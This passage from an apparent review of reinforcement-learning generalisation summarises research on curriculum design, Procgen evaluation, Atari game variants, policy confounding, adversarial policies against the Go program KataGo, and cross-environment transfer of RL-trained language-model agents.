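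The bound limits only the difference between two scores, and both can be low. When Garcin and colleagues prioritised levels that were hard for the probe to identify, its accuracy fell to 19% and the gap shrank more than with any other method they compared. But those agents learned less in training and scored worst on unseen levels.

### Choosing levels to suit the agent

Randomly placed walls rarely form anything like a real maze, so training on many random levels may teach an agent little about mazes. A second program could instead search for levels on which the agent fails, but the easiest way to make it fail is to wall off the goal, which makes the level unsolvable.

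*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a method called PAIRED, which trains two agents alongside the level designer. The designer's reward is the second agent's score minus the first's, an estimate of the first agent's regret. The designer gets no reward for an impossible level, because both agents fail. It gets the most reward for levels that the second agent can solve and the first cannot, so it has to find harder levels as the first agent improves.

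Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on human-designed mazes, with 50 trials of each method per maze. The PAIRED agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of trials and Maze in 18%. Agents trained on random levels never solved either. Agents trained against a designer that minimised their score solved Labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved Maze. All the methods did well on easier layouts, so the benefit appeared only where the test required long routes around walls.

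PAIRED depends on a good estimate of regret, which nobody can calculate exactly without knowing the best possible policy. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem worsens in larger environments. They propose a better estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler score, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on a level. The score is highest for levels the agent solves half the time and zero for those it always or never solves.

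*Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) makes the broadest comparison so far. It trained five simulated four-legged robots to walk over rough ground, using 14 ways of choosing the terrain. It included a non-adaptive control that shrinks every random terrain to a tenth of its full difficulty. The table gives success rates for one robot, the Unitree Go1, on fairly easy random terrain and on structured terrain such as stairs and trenches, which no method used in training.

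| Training terrain | Random terrain | Structured terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% |
| Random, always easy | 61.6% | 38.6% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% |
| Harder after success, easier after failure | 62.3% | 45.8% |

PAIRED and the easy control both beat full-range random terrain on the structured test. The easy control averaged higher than PAIRED there for four of the five robots, though two of these differences were under two points. The standard robotics method in the last row of the table was among the best more often than any other method. Adapting the terrain to the robot can therefore help, but much of the apparent benefit of an elaborate terrain designer may come from not starting with terrain that is too hard. PAIRED's large advantage in the 2020 mazes does not reliably extend to walking.

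Garcin and colleagues demonstrate another problem with automatic design, using a grid world where the agent sees only adjacent squares. In the target levels, moss becomes more common near the goal and lava less common, so a good agent follows the moss. A design method that doesn't account for this pattern produces many levels that break it, and the agent learns behaviour that doesn't suit the target levels. The established design methods had small generalisation gaps here only because their agents did badly on both training-type and unseen levels.

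Garcin and colleagues' own method, DRED, trains a generative model on 512 example levels and mixes the levels it generates with the originals. On unseen levels of the same kind, DRED agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method. On levels nine times as large, they solved three times as many. The generated levels helped because they preserved the relation between the moss and the goal, which the agent needed at test time.

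### What the agent does within a level

Two agents can train on the same levels and still have different experiences, because each agent's choices determine which parts of a level it sees. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) isolates this effect in a five-by-five grid. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, with the goal four steps away along the edge. At test time, it starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agent keeps a separate table entry for each action in each square, so what it learns about one square cannot spread to another through a neural network.

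Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. One agent usually takes the action it rates highest and occasionally a random one. The other favours actions it has seldom tried. Both soon find the shortest route in training, but when they start from the new corner, the first agent does poorly and its results vary widely over 100 runs, while the second reliably finds the best route. After the first agent finds the route along the edge, it rarely visits the far corner, so its table entries there remain unreliable. This doesn't affect its training score, because it never uses those entries on the training route.

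The same weakness matters in larger games when an agent on an unseen level makes a mistake and ends up in a state it rarely visited in training. Malik and colleagues' Strong Proximity condition required a shared policy that is good from every state. An agent that has practised only its best route has not learned such a policy, even if one exists.

For Procgen, Jiang and colleagues trained several value estimates at once and sent the agent towards situations where the estimates disagreed in ways that more experience could resolve. On unseen levels, this achieved almost three times the median score of the best earlier method that, like this one, derives its policy from learned action values. Its average score only matched that of the strongest method of another type. The Procgen result is harder to interpret than the grid result because better exploration can also improve training performance,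 which may partly explain the higher test scores.

*Explore-Go* (2024) argues that this reasoning applies mainly to situations the agent could have reached in training, like the far corner of the grid. Exploring cannot take an agent into a maze that is absent from its training set. A follow-up, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), contends that exploration can still help with such mazes, because an agent that practises from many unnecessary positions gets more varied experience of the same task and so learns to solve unseen levels from more positions.

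Imitation learning provides some evidence for the value of exploration. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) hides part of the task from the expert who provides the demonstrations, so the expert has to search. Agents that copied these less efficient demonstrations did better on unseen tasks than agents that copied a fully informed expert.

### Where Procgen scores stand

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) still uses the standard test, training agents on the first 200 levels of each game and testing them on an unlimited number of others. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) matched or exceeded the best methods of the time by letting agents see several successive frames and enlarging the network. These changes reduced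 the optimality gap, which is roughly how far the average score falls short of a target of 1, from 0.58 to 0.36.

Averages hide large differences between games. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with one that presses buttons at random on the same levels. In heist, where the agent has to collect keys and open locks, agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on their training levels, against 3.54 for random play. On unseen levels they scored 3.00, against 3.15 for random play, so there was no detectable transfer. Without the random-play scores, the gap of 3.94 between training and unseen levels might suggest that about half of the skill transferred. By Keshari's reading, Cobbe and colleagues' original heist agents also ended near chance on unseen levels in the easier version.

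Random play scored 3.28 in Procgen's version of CoinRun, where completing a level is worth 10. Some of the 67% that agents in the original CoinRun achieved after training on 100 levels may therefore have required no skill, although the two versions differ.

Keshari also found that the result can depend on how the tester chooses actions from the probabilities a policy assigns them. The tester can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most likely action. In miner, a digging game, the same trained agents scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most likely action, while random play scored 1.17. All eleven published codebases he examined that test on unseen levels used sampling for agents of this type, nine of them without an explicit choice in the evaluation code. The miner agents had only 8 million steps of training and were weaker than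 standard ones, so the size of the effect may differ for well-trained agents.

### New levels and new worlds

Even a perfect score on unseen levels shows only that behaviour transfers to new levels from the generator used in training. These levels share everything that the generator's programmers held constant. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so the test cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the coin from one that runs right.

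Success on new instances is also a poor predictor of success elsewhere. For another of Gilewicz and colleagues' robots, two training methods had similar success rates on random terrain (59.0% and 60.1%) but different rates on structured terrain (30.1% and 42.8%, respectively). For three of the five robots, the best method on random terrain was not the best on structured terrain.

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) shows how specific the benefit can be. The experimenters trained a robot to handle one object in 1, 4, 8 or 16 scenes. Training in 16 scenes instead of one raised success in unseen scenes by 31 or 36.5 percentage points, depending on the training method. With unseen objects, however, the robot did worse under both methods than it had with its starting policy, a case of negative transfer. Training on more objects, with one scene for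 each, worked better overall.

For language-model agents, *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more experience of the same tasks, adding tasks under fixed rules, and adding environments with new rules. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much each kind of variety is worth. They defined the loss as −log(success rate) on held-out tests and fitted it to a curve of the form

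loss = *K* × *N*^(−α) + a constant

where *N* is the amount of one kind of variety, *K* is a scale factor and the constant is the loss that no amount of that variety removes. A larger α means that adding variety helps more. The last column of the table converts their exponents into the fall in the removable loss each time *N* doubles.

| What increases | α | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds or starting states in the same world | 0.07 | 5% |
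| Repeated attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| New tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| New tools, rules or ways of checking success | 0.28 | 18% |
| New worlds (e.g. another app, website or code repository) | 0.44 | 26% |

The exponents come from different models and domains, and He and colleagues defend their ranking but not their exact values. New seeds, the kind of variety closest to new Procgen levels, ranked last. New tasks also had almost no effect when the agent had few environments to train in.

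Adding environments also brings diminishing returns. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments for a tool-using language model from 0 to 1,978, and its average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The score rose sharply between 10 and 500 environments and less after that.

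## Experiments that move a trained game player to a variant of its game

New Procgen levels keep the rules of the game, but many cartridges for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, contain numbered variants of a game that change the rules, the physics or the picture. The original designers made these variants to give human players fresh challenges, not to make a learning program look good or bad.

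### The designers' own variants

Rusu and colleagues used every variant of three of these games, 72 in all.

- In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen and shoots at descending aliens from behind three shields. Five changes can each be on or off: a wider cannon, moving shields, zigzagging bombs, faster bombs and invisible aliens. That makes 32 variants.
- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The paddle can be narrower, there are three sets of rules, and the player may be able to steer the ball or catch it, or may face an invisible wall. That makes 24.
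- In Freeway, a collision knocks the chicken back either one lane or all the way to the kerb. Traffic has four densities, and vehicles move at constant or random speeds. That makes 16.

They tested the agents trained on each basic game on its other variants, first without further training and then after 10 million steps of fine-tuning. The table gives median scores across each game's variants, calculated from their results, as a percentage of the scores of native experts, which were trained for 200 million steps.

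| Game | Basic-game agent, zero-shot | Fresh agent, 10 million steps | Basic-game agent, 10 million more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 9% | 16% | 64% |
| Breakout | 58% | 38% | 100% |
| Freeway | 3% | 27% | 57% |

In Space Invaders and Freeway, the transferred agent typically did worse at first than a fresh agent did after a short training, but with the same short training it did far better. For example, in Freeway with slightly denser traffic, the basic-game agent averaged 0.4 crossings per game, down from 33 in the basic game. After fine-tuning it averaged 24, compared with 6 for a fresh agent and 26 for the native experts, so its earlier training sped up learning even though its behaviour had not transferred.

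A low zero-shot score need not mean that the variant is hard. With the wider cannon, which is an easier target for bombs, native experts scored 1,939 points, not much below the 2,168 that experts scored in the basic game. The agent from the basic game scored 106 with the wider cannon. It had plausibly learned to dodge by margins that only suited the old width, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

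### When changes come in combination

Rusu and colleagues used analysis of variance to split the variation in scores into parts. Each change, such as faster bombs, accounts for one part on its own. Another part, called the interaction, depends on which changes occur together. If each change added or subtracted a fixed number of points regardless of the others, the interaction would be no larger than the differences between repeated training runs.

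It was much larger in all three games. Every change except zigzagging bombs also had a detectable effect on zero-shot scores by itself, but adding up those effects would not have predicted the agent's score in a combined variant.

Part of this result arises because the agent can lose only so many points. In Space Invaders, the wider cannon lowered the basic-game agent's score by 2,062 points, and moving shields lowered it by 1,740. If these effects simply added, the two changes together would have lowered the score by 3,802 points, but the agent had only 2,168 to lose. Any two sufficiently damaging changes will therefore show an interaction when the analysis uses raw scores, as this one did.

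Under Breakout's ordinary rules, adding an invisible wall cut the basic-game agent's score from 265 to 22, a loss of 92%. Under the "Breakthru" rules, where the ball passes through bricks instead of bouncing off them, the same change cut its score from 317 to 198, a loss of 38%. The loss was probably smaller because aim matters less when the ball keeps going.

Combining changes can also hurt fine-tuning in ways that testing each change separately would not reveal. In Freeway, sending the chicken back to the kerb after each collision did not lower the agent's score, and with the second-densest traffic the agent reached 41% of the native experts' score after fine-tuning. With both changes, the fine-tuned agent scored zero, below the fresh agent's 3%, possibly because an agent that never gets across never earns a reward to learn from.

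The basic game was often not the best place to start, especially for variants with several changes. Rusu and colleagues also took the three experts from other variants that did best in the target variant and picked one of them at random in each episode. The median score was then above 40% in all three games. However, this strategy requires testing all the experts in the target variant first, which loses part of the saving expected from transfer.

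### Scores above 100%

Transferred agents beat native experts mainly in Timed Breakout. The ball and bricks behave as in ordinary Breakout, but the screen shows the elapsed seconds instead of the score, and the player has to clear one wall as fast as possible instead of two. In the simplest timed variant, native experts scored 72. The agent trained on the basic game scored 117 without further training, or 163% of the experts' score.

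The high percentage overstates how well the agent transferred, because the experts scored poorly. Fresh agents trained for only 10 million steps scored 82, more than the experts did after 200 million. The transferred agent's own score was less than half the 265 it reached in ordinary Breakout, although part of the fall may reflect the shorter task.

The experts in basic Space Invaders also scored far below what was possible. When Rusu and colleagues trained them on the same game for another 10 million steps, with newly tuned settings, their score rose from 2,168 to 33,090. A native expert's score therefore roughly indicates what the same algorithm achieves with a given amount of training and given settings, but it is a poor guide to the highest score possible in the game. Expert-normalised scores are safer to interpret alongside the raw scores.

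### Training that fits the first game less closely

If agents fail in a variant because they fit the basic game too closely, discouraging a close fit should help. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tried this in 13 variants of four games. The games were the same three and Hero, an action game with increasingly hard levels. Their agent was the deep Q-network (DQN), the first program to learn many Atari games from screen pixels. They trained it with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the network's weights, and with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

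They argued that DQN agents with suitable regularisation of this kind can transfer effectively, both zero-shot and with fine-tuning. According to Rusu and colleagues, this came with lower final performance, which makes sense if some of an unregularised agent's score comes from details peculiar to its training game. Rusu and colleagues shared the intuition that smaller weights help and chose training settings that keep weights from growing, but they reported no comparison isolating the effect of doing so.

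### Making the game easier

The Atari designers mostly made their variants harder, so a drop in score can always partly reflect the difficulty of the new game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, made the games easier instead. They altered the console's memory while a game was running, which let them stop the traffic, remove enemies or recolour objects. They then tested trained agents on 32 of these variations across 17 games, without further training.

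For 15 of the games, people also played the original and one variation. The table gives typical scores before and after the change for three common learning algorithms and for people.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still in line | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
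| Kangaroo: no enemies | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Pong: opponent pauses after each return | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in a bank-robbing game with extra police cars and clearly worse in Ms Pac-Man with a new maze. Neither change obviously simplifies the game. IMPALA held up best among the agents that learn from pixels, but it still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

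Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly in them, so these proportions don't measure how often an agent fails when its game gets easier. Elsewhere in their results, agents took full advantage of an easier game. In the shooting game Star Gunner, DQN's score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 when the flying enemies stopped moving. PPO averaged only 8 crossings in the stopped-car version of Freeway shown in the table, but 39 in another version, where the cars had stopped at the edge.

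The reasons for failure also differ from game to game. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the paddle's. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that agents do this. If the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent, its paddle no longer indicates the ball's height, but the ball is still visible. An agent that had learned to track the ball would play almost as well as before, so the collapse in performance is good evidence that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle as a shortcut.

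In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her joey and rescue it. The trained agents had learned to prioritize killing enemies over the rescue, and they scored almost nothing in a variant without enemies.

Other results are harder to interpret because the variant, with a red ball or a row of motionless ice floes, shows the network images it has never processed. A bad score shows that the policy depends on the old colour or movement, but not that the agent had mistaken it for something important. Blüml and colleagues attribute such failures to shortcuts too, but the scores alone don't justify that conclusion.

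Other agents received only masks marking the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. When the player's boxer turned red in the game Boxing, a pixel-based agent's score fell from 99 to −1, while a mask-based agent's fell from 94 to 80. Against the pausing Pong opponent, the mask-based design dropped only from 18 to 12. But in Freeway with all the cars standing still, it went from 33 crossings to none. The masks removed some irrelevant cues but did not make the agent's rule for crossing more general.

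### Is the comparison with people fair?

One objection is that people know a great deal before they play the game. They know what a road is, that stationary cars are harmless and that a red ball bounces like any other, whereas the agents began with random networks. On this view, the experiment compares a lifetime of learning with a few weeks of training on one game, so people's better results are weak evidence about the learning algorithms.

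The reply is right that the comparison is uneven, and the study's design makes it more so. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 and then played the variation for 15. They could keep learning throughout, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Because participants always played the variation last, some of their improvement may come from practice. The agents, however, had far more experience of the game than any participant, since 200 million frames amount to about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second.

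People also had less skill to lose. In Pong they averaged −15, where random play gets about −21, and in Boxing they did slightly worse than random play. In the altered Pong game, DQN and PPO still scored about the same as the participants in absolute terms. (The final sample was 128 people spread over 15 games, so the averages for single games are rough as well.)

None of this changes the finding that the agents transferred poorly, because the drop in performance compares each agent with itself. An agent that crosses moving traffic 27 times in a game and then can't cross stationary traffic once has learned something much narrower than crossing roads. The human scores are useful mainly as evidence that the variations are easier for somebody who understands the game. Native experts trained in each variation would have been a better control for the algorithms, since they would show what a network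 can learn without human knowledge.

Flexible transfer may also depend mostly on prior knowledge. If so, the remedy is to give agents broader experience or better built-in assumptions before they learn the game. Blüml and colleagues favour better built-in assumptions.

### A habit that is right only on the usual path

The misleading cue in Pong was part of the game. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) describe how an agent can create such a cue through its own behaviour, an effect they call policy confounding.

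The simplest example is a small grid maze, a corridor with an upper and a lower row. The agent sees a green or purple signal only once, at the start. A green goal and a purple goal are at the far end. The agent receives +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other, and −0.1 for every step. It can remember what it has seen, and at first sight it must remember the signal until it reaches a goal.

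After some training, though, the agent always takes the upper row when the signal is green and the lower row when it is purple. From then on, the agent can choose the correct goal from its position alone, going to the green goal whenever it is in the upper row, and the network can stop using the signal. Suau and colleagues tested such agents in the same maze with a patch of ice in the middle, which makes them slide into the other row.

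| Signal | Row after the middle | Correct goal | Goal chosen by habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Upper (usual path) | Green | Green |
| Purple | Lower (usual path) | Purple | Purple |
| Green | Lower (after sliding) | Green | Purple |
| Purple | Upper (after sliding) | Purple | Green |

In statistics, "confounding" means that a hidden common influence makes two things go together. Here the policy links the row to the signal. When the agent follows its policy, being in the upper row means that the signal was green, but if an experimenter places the agent there, its row gives no information about the signal.

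Suau and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, which learns only from data collected by its current policy. The agents' scores in the icy maze rose early in training, then fell as they settled on a fixed route. Their scores in the ordinary maze, where they trained, stayed high, so the training scores did not reveal that further training was making transfer worse.

Every position in the test was also possible in the original maze. *Bad Habits* calls this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation, meaning that the agent can't cope with unfamiliar paths through a familiar environment. The agent in Jiang and colleagues' five-by-five grid had a related problem, but it had never learned what to do in the far corner. The agent in the icy maze had used the signal earlier in training and then stopped using it.

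The remedies all widen the range of paths in the training data. DQN learns from a store of past experience, including experience from old policies. It did well on the ice when the store held 100,000 steps, but its score there declined when the store held only the latest 10,000. Letting DQN take a random action 10% of the time fixed this. PPO stopped deteriorating when random actions replaced 20% of its own. Such noise was not enough in another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key before going to a door, and the test started it near the door without the key.

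These are teaching examples, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the effect is in realistic tasks. They cite earlier reports of similar habits in larger environments, where agents relied on a timer, their own posture or their previous actions to decide what to do next. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists five studies with evidence of the effect.

### Searching for the opponent that beats a Go program

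The experiments so far test a few hand-picked variants, so an agent could succeed in all of them and still fail in one that nobody tried. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used a second learning agent to automatically find conditions in which a very strong agent fails.

The target of this experiment was KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. The rules and the board stayed the same, and only the opponent changed. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, so its training opponents played much as it did. The new opponent, an adversary, trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query the copy's network but not inspect or alter it, and it could make only legal moves.

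The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played straight from its network without searching ahead. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against premature passing, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

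The researchers then trained another opponent against the protected version of KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capture it. Training this opponent took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows its results against KataGo without the protective rule. Search is the number of positions KataGo examines before each move, and at 4,096 it is already much stronger than the best human players.

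| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Searching more positions helped, but searching 10 million takes over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware.

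KataGo lost 97% of its games to an opponent trained to exploit it, but this is a worst case and doesn't show how often it would fail against ordinary opponents. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for years without anyone exploiting the weakness, as far as Wang and colleagues knew. Malik and colleagues' mazes also describe a worst case, but they were built to be impossible, whereas the Go weakness exists in a widely used program and a person can exploit it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. He even won after giving it nine free stones, an enormous advantage.

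Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, shared KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, so it often predicted the other programs' moves wrongly. People who used the ring strategy beat both programs.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The adversary's win rate fell steadily. The adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network from May 2023 that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as before. It won 47% of 400 games against the same network when the network searched 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games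 when the network searched 100,000.

The attacking program still won by capturing a ring of stones, in a slightly different way. KataGo had learned to defend against one form of the attack, but that defence did not work against a similar form. The retraining did make KataGo harder to beat, and Wang and colleagues think that much more of it might make a successful attack impractical.

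## Experiments that train language-model agents in one environment and test them in others

Unlike the Atari and Go programs, a language model has already learned a great deal before agent training, so skills it learns in one environment might transfer more easily to others. To find out, researchers post-train a pretrained model with RL in one text environment, then test it in several others without further training. They compare its results with those of the same model before RL post-training.

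### Environments, models and training method

Xi and colleagues used five environments. In each one, the agent reads a description of its situation and replies with a command.

- In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it looks for a product that fits a customer's description.
- In SearchQA, it answers questions with the help of a search engine.
- In TextCraft, it crafts items from the video game Minecraft.
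- In ALFWorld, it does household chores, such as slicing an apple.
- In BabyAI, it follows simple instructions in a grid world, such as going to a red ball.

Scores run from 0 to 100. They are the percentage of tasks completed in SearchQA, TextCraft and ALFWorld, and graded rewards in WebShop and BabyAI.

The models were two versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). The other agent experiments in this section used one of these or the 8B version of Llama 3.1. These small models came out in 2024 and are much weaker than current frontier models. Their results show what this kind of training can do to a model, but not how well today's best agents transfer.

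The training method in all these experiments is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, usually eight, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure an advantage of −0.6. Training then makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempts more likely, and everything in the failed ones less likely. This reinforces whatever the successes had in common, which may be a general skill or a habit that only works in that environment. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the task.

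### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi and colleagues first tested a small change of regime. They divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how well the untrained 7B model did on them, and trained separate agents on each half. The table shows the 7B model's scores on hard test tasks. The last column divides the gain from training on easy tasks by the gain from training on hard ones, so the agent trained on hard tasks serves as the native expert.

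| Environment | Before training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of the expert's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

Transfer was strong in every case. In WebShop, for example, training on easy tasks raised the score on hard tasks by 60.1 points, nearly as much as training on the hard tasks did.

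Some of what the agents learned was probably basic, such as which commands work and how to avoid wasting turns. After the 3B model trained on easy BabyAI tasks, its average attempt took 4.2 turns instead of 10.8, and it wrote about a quarter as much text. Such habits help with both easy and hard tasks in the same environment, but much less in an environment with different commands.

### Unseen environments

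The next table gives the 7B model's score in each environment before RL post-training, then the change in points after training in a single environment. Bold figures are for the training environment.

| | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Trained in WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
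| Trained in SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| Trained in TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| Trained in ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| Trained in BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model gained 51 points where it trained and 3.3 in the others. Scores in the other environments rose in 15 of 20 cases for the 7B model and 13 of 20 for the 3B model, but many of the changes were only a point or two. Xi and colleagues report one score for each condition and give no measure of how much scores would vary across repeated training runs, so the smallest changes may be noise.

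The largest held-out gain, from SearchQA to WebShop, may have come from better searching. Before training, the model tended to paste the customer's whole request into WebShop's search bar, which returned many irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and was better at picking them out of the results. Both environments reward good searching, though one is about trivia and the other about shopping, so searching is the shared element in Thorndike and Woodworth's terms.

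Gains also depended on the test environment. Training in other environments raised the 7B model's BabyAI score by 10.6 points on average, about half as much as training in BabyAI itself. The average change was about zero in SearchQA and −1.4 points in ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easier to transfer to because they need less background knowledge, and that SearchQA and ALFWorld are harder because they accept only exact commands and give little feedback. For example, ALFWorld responds to an invalid command with only "Nothing happens."

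Xi and colleagues classify their environments by five properties, including strict commands, infrequent rewards and the need for world knowledge. These properties can't fully explain how well agents transfer, because TextCraft and ALFWorld match on all five, yet agents trained in other environments usually improved in TextCraft and often got worse in ALFWorld.

Xi and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-5-mini, sort the agents' failures into eight types. Overconfidence, where an agent settles on an answer and stops checking, made up more than 10% of failures in every setting. In SearchQA, agents often guessed instead of searching, whether they had trained there (23.8% of failures) or elsewhere (21.2%). The clearest difference was in WebShop, where contradicting or forgetting earlier steps accounted for 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among those trained elsewhere.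 Because the agents trained in WebShop also failed much less often, the difference in how often agents made these errors was larger than the difference in their shares of failures.

### Did a list of valid actions cause the worst failure?

Training in BabyAI cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25, the worst result in the table. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to BabyAI's interface, which, unlike those of the other four environments, shows the agent a list of valid actions at every turn. They argue that the agent came to depend on the list, planned less, and then could not produce valid actions in an environment without one.

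If this explanation is right, the trained behaviour depends on the list of available actions in the training interface, and developers could improve transfer by removing the list. But Xi and colleagues' own results fit the explanation poorly. The 3B model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. Its ALFWorld score fell from 13.19 to 4.50, but the 7B model improved slightly there, even though ALFWorld rejects invalid commands without explanation and should therefore be hard for an agent that needs a list.

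In a project at Stanford University, students tested the idea by training the 3B model twice in BabyAI, once with the list at every turn and once with only some general examples of commands at the start. The two agents improved about equally, from 0.273 to 0.321 with the list and 0.323 without it (on a scale from 0 to 1). When the students hid the list during testing, the agent that had always trained with it scored 0.273, well above the 0.188 that the untrained model scored without the list. The agent had therefore not become dependent on the list, at least in BabyAI.

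The other half of the project is less informative because the untrained model completed only about one ALFWorld game in 80, which left almost no room for training to make it worse. Both trained agents also completed about one in 80, and adding a BabyAI-style list to ALFWorld made no difference. The students did not test the 7B model or WebShop, where the original collapse happened. Their agents also gained only 5 points in BabyAI, compared with 25 for Xi and colleagues' 3B model.

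The students think that the agent learned a simple routine: look for a suitable object, go straight to it and act. That works in BabyAI. In one ALFWorld game, the agent had to heat an apple and throw it away. It found no apple in the fridge, took a potato instead and got stuck trying to heat and cool it. This reasonably explains why BabyAI skills are of little use in ALFWorld, but it doesn't explain the collapse in WebShop, whose cause is still unknown. The list now looks like an unlikely cause.

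### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment until it stopped improving and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs of environments. The model forgot little, losing an average of 2 points in the first environment after training in the second. The largest loss was 9 points, in TextCraft after training in SearchQA.

The earlier training did not help much with the later environment, though. Sequential training led to a higher final score than training in the later environment alone in 5 of the 20 pairs, but on average the score was 2.3 points lower. In one pair, an agent trained in ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 in BabyAI, compared with 88.8 for one trained only in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues nevertheless say that sequential training does at least as well. The earlier training may still have made learning faster, which final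 scores do not measure.

The order of training greatly affected scores in environments where the agents had not trained. Agents trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6 in TextCraft, while those trained in the reverse order scored 25.0. Xi and colleagues attribute the higher score to moving from an easy environment to a hard one. Training in BabyAI again hurt performance in WebShop, lowering the score of an agent trained in TextCraft from 38.3 to 23.0.

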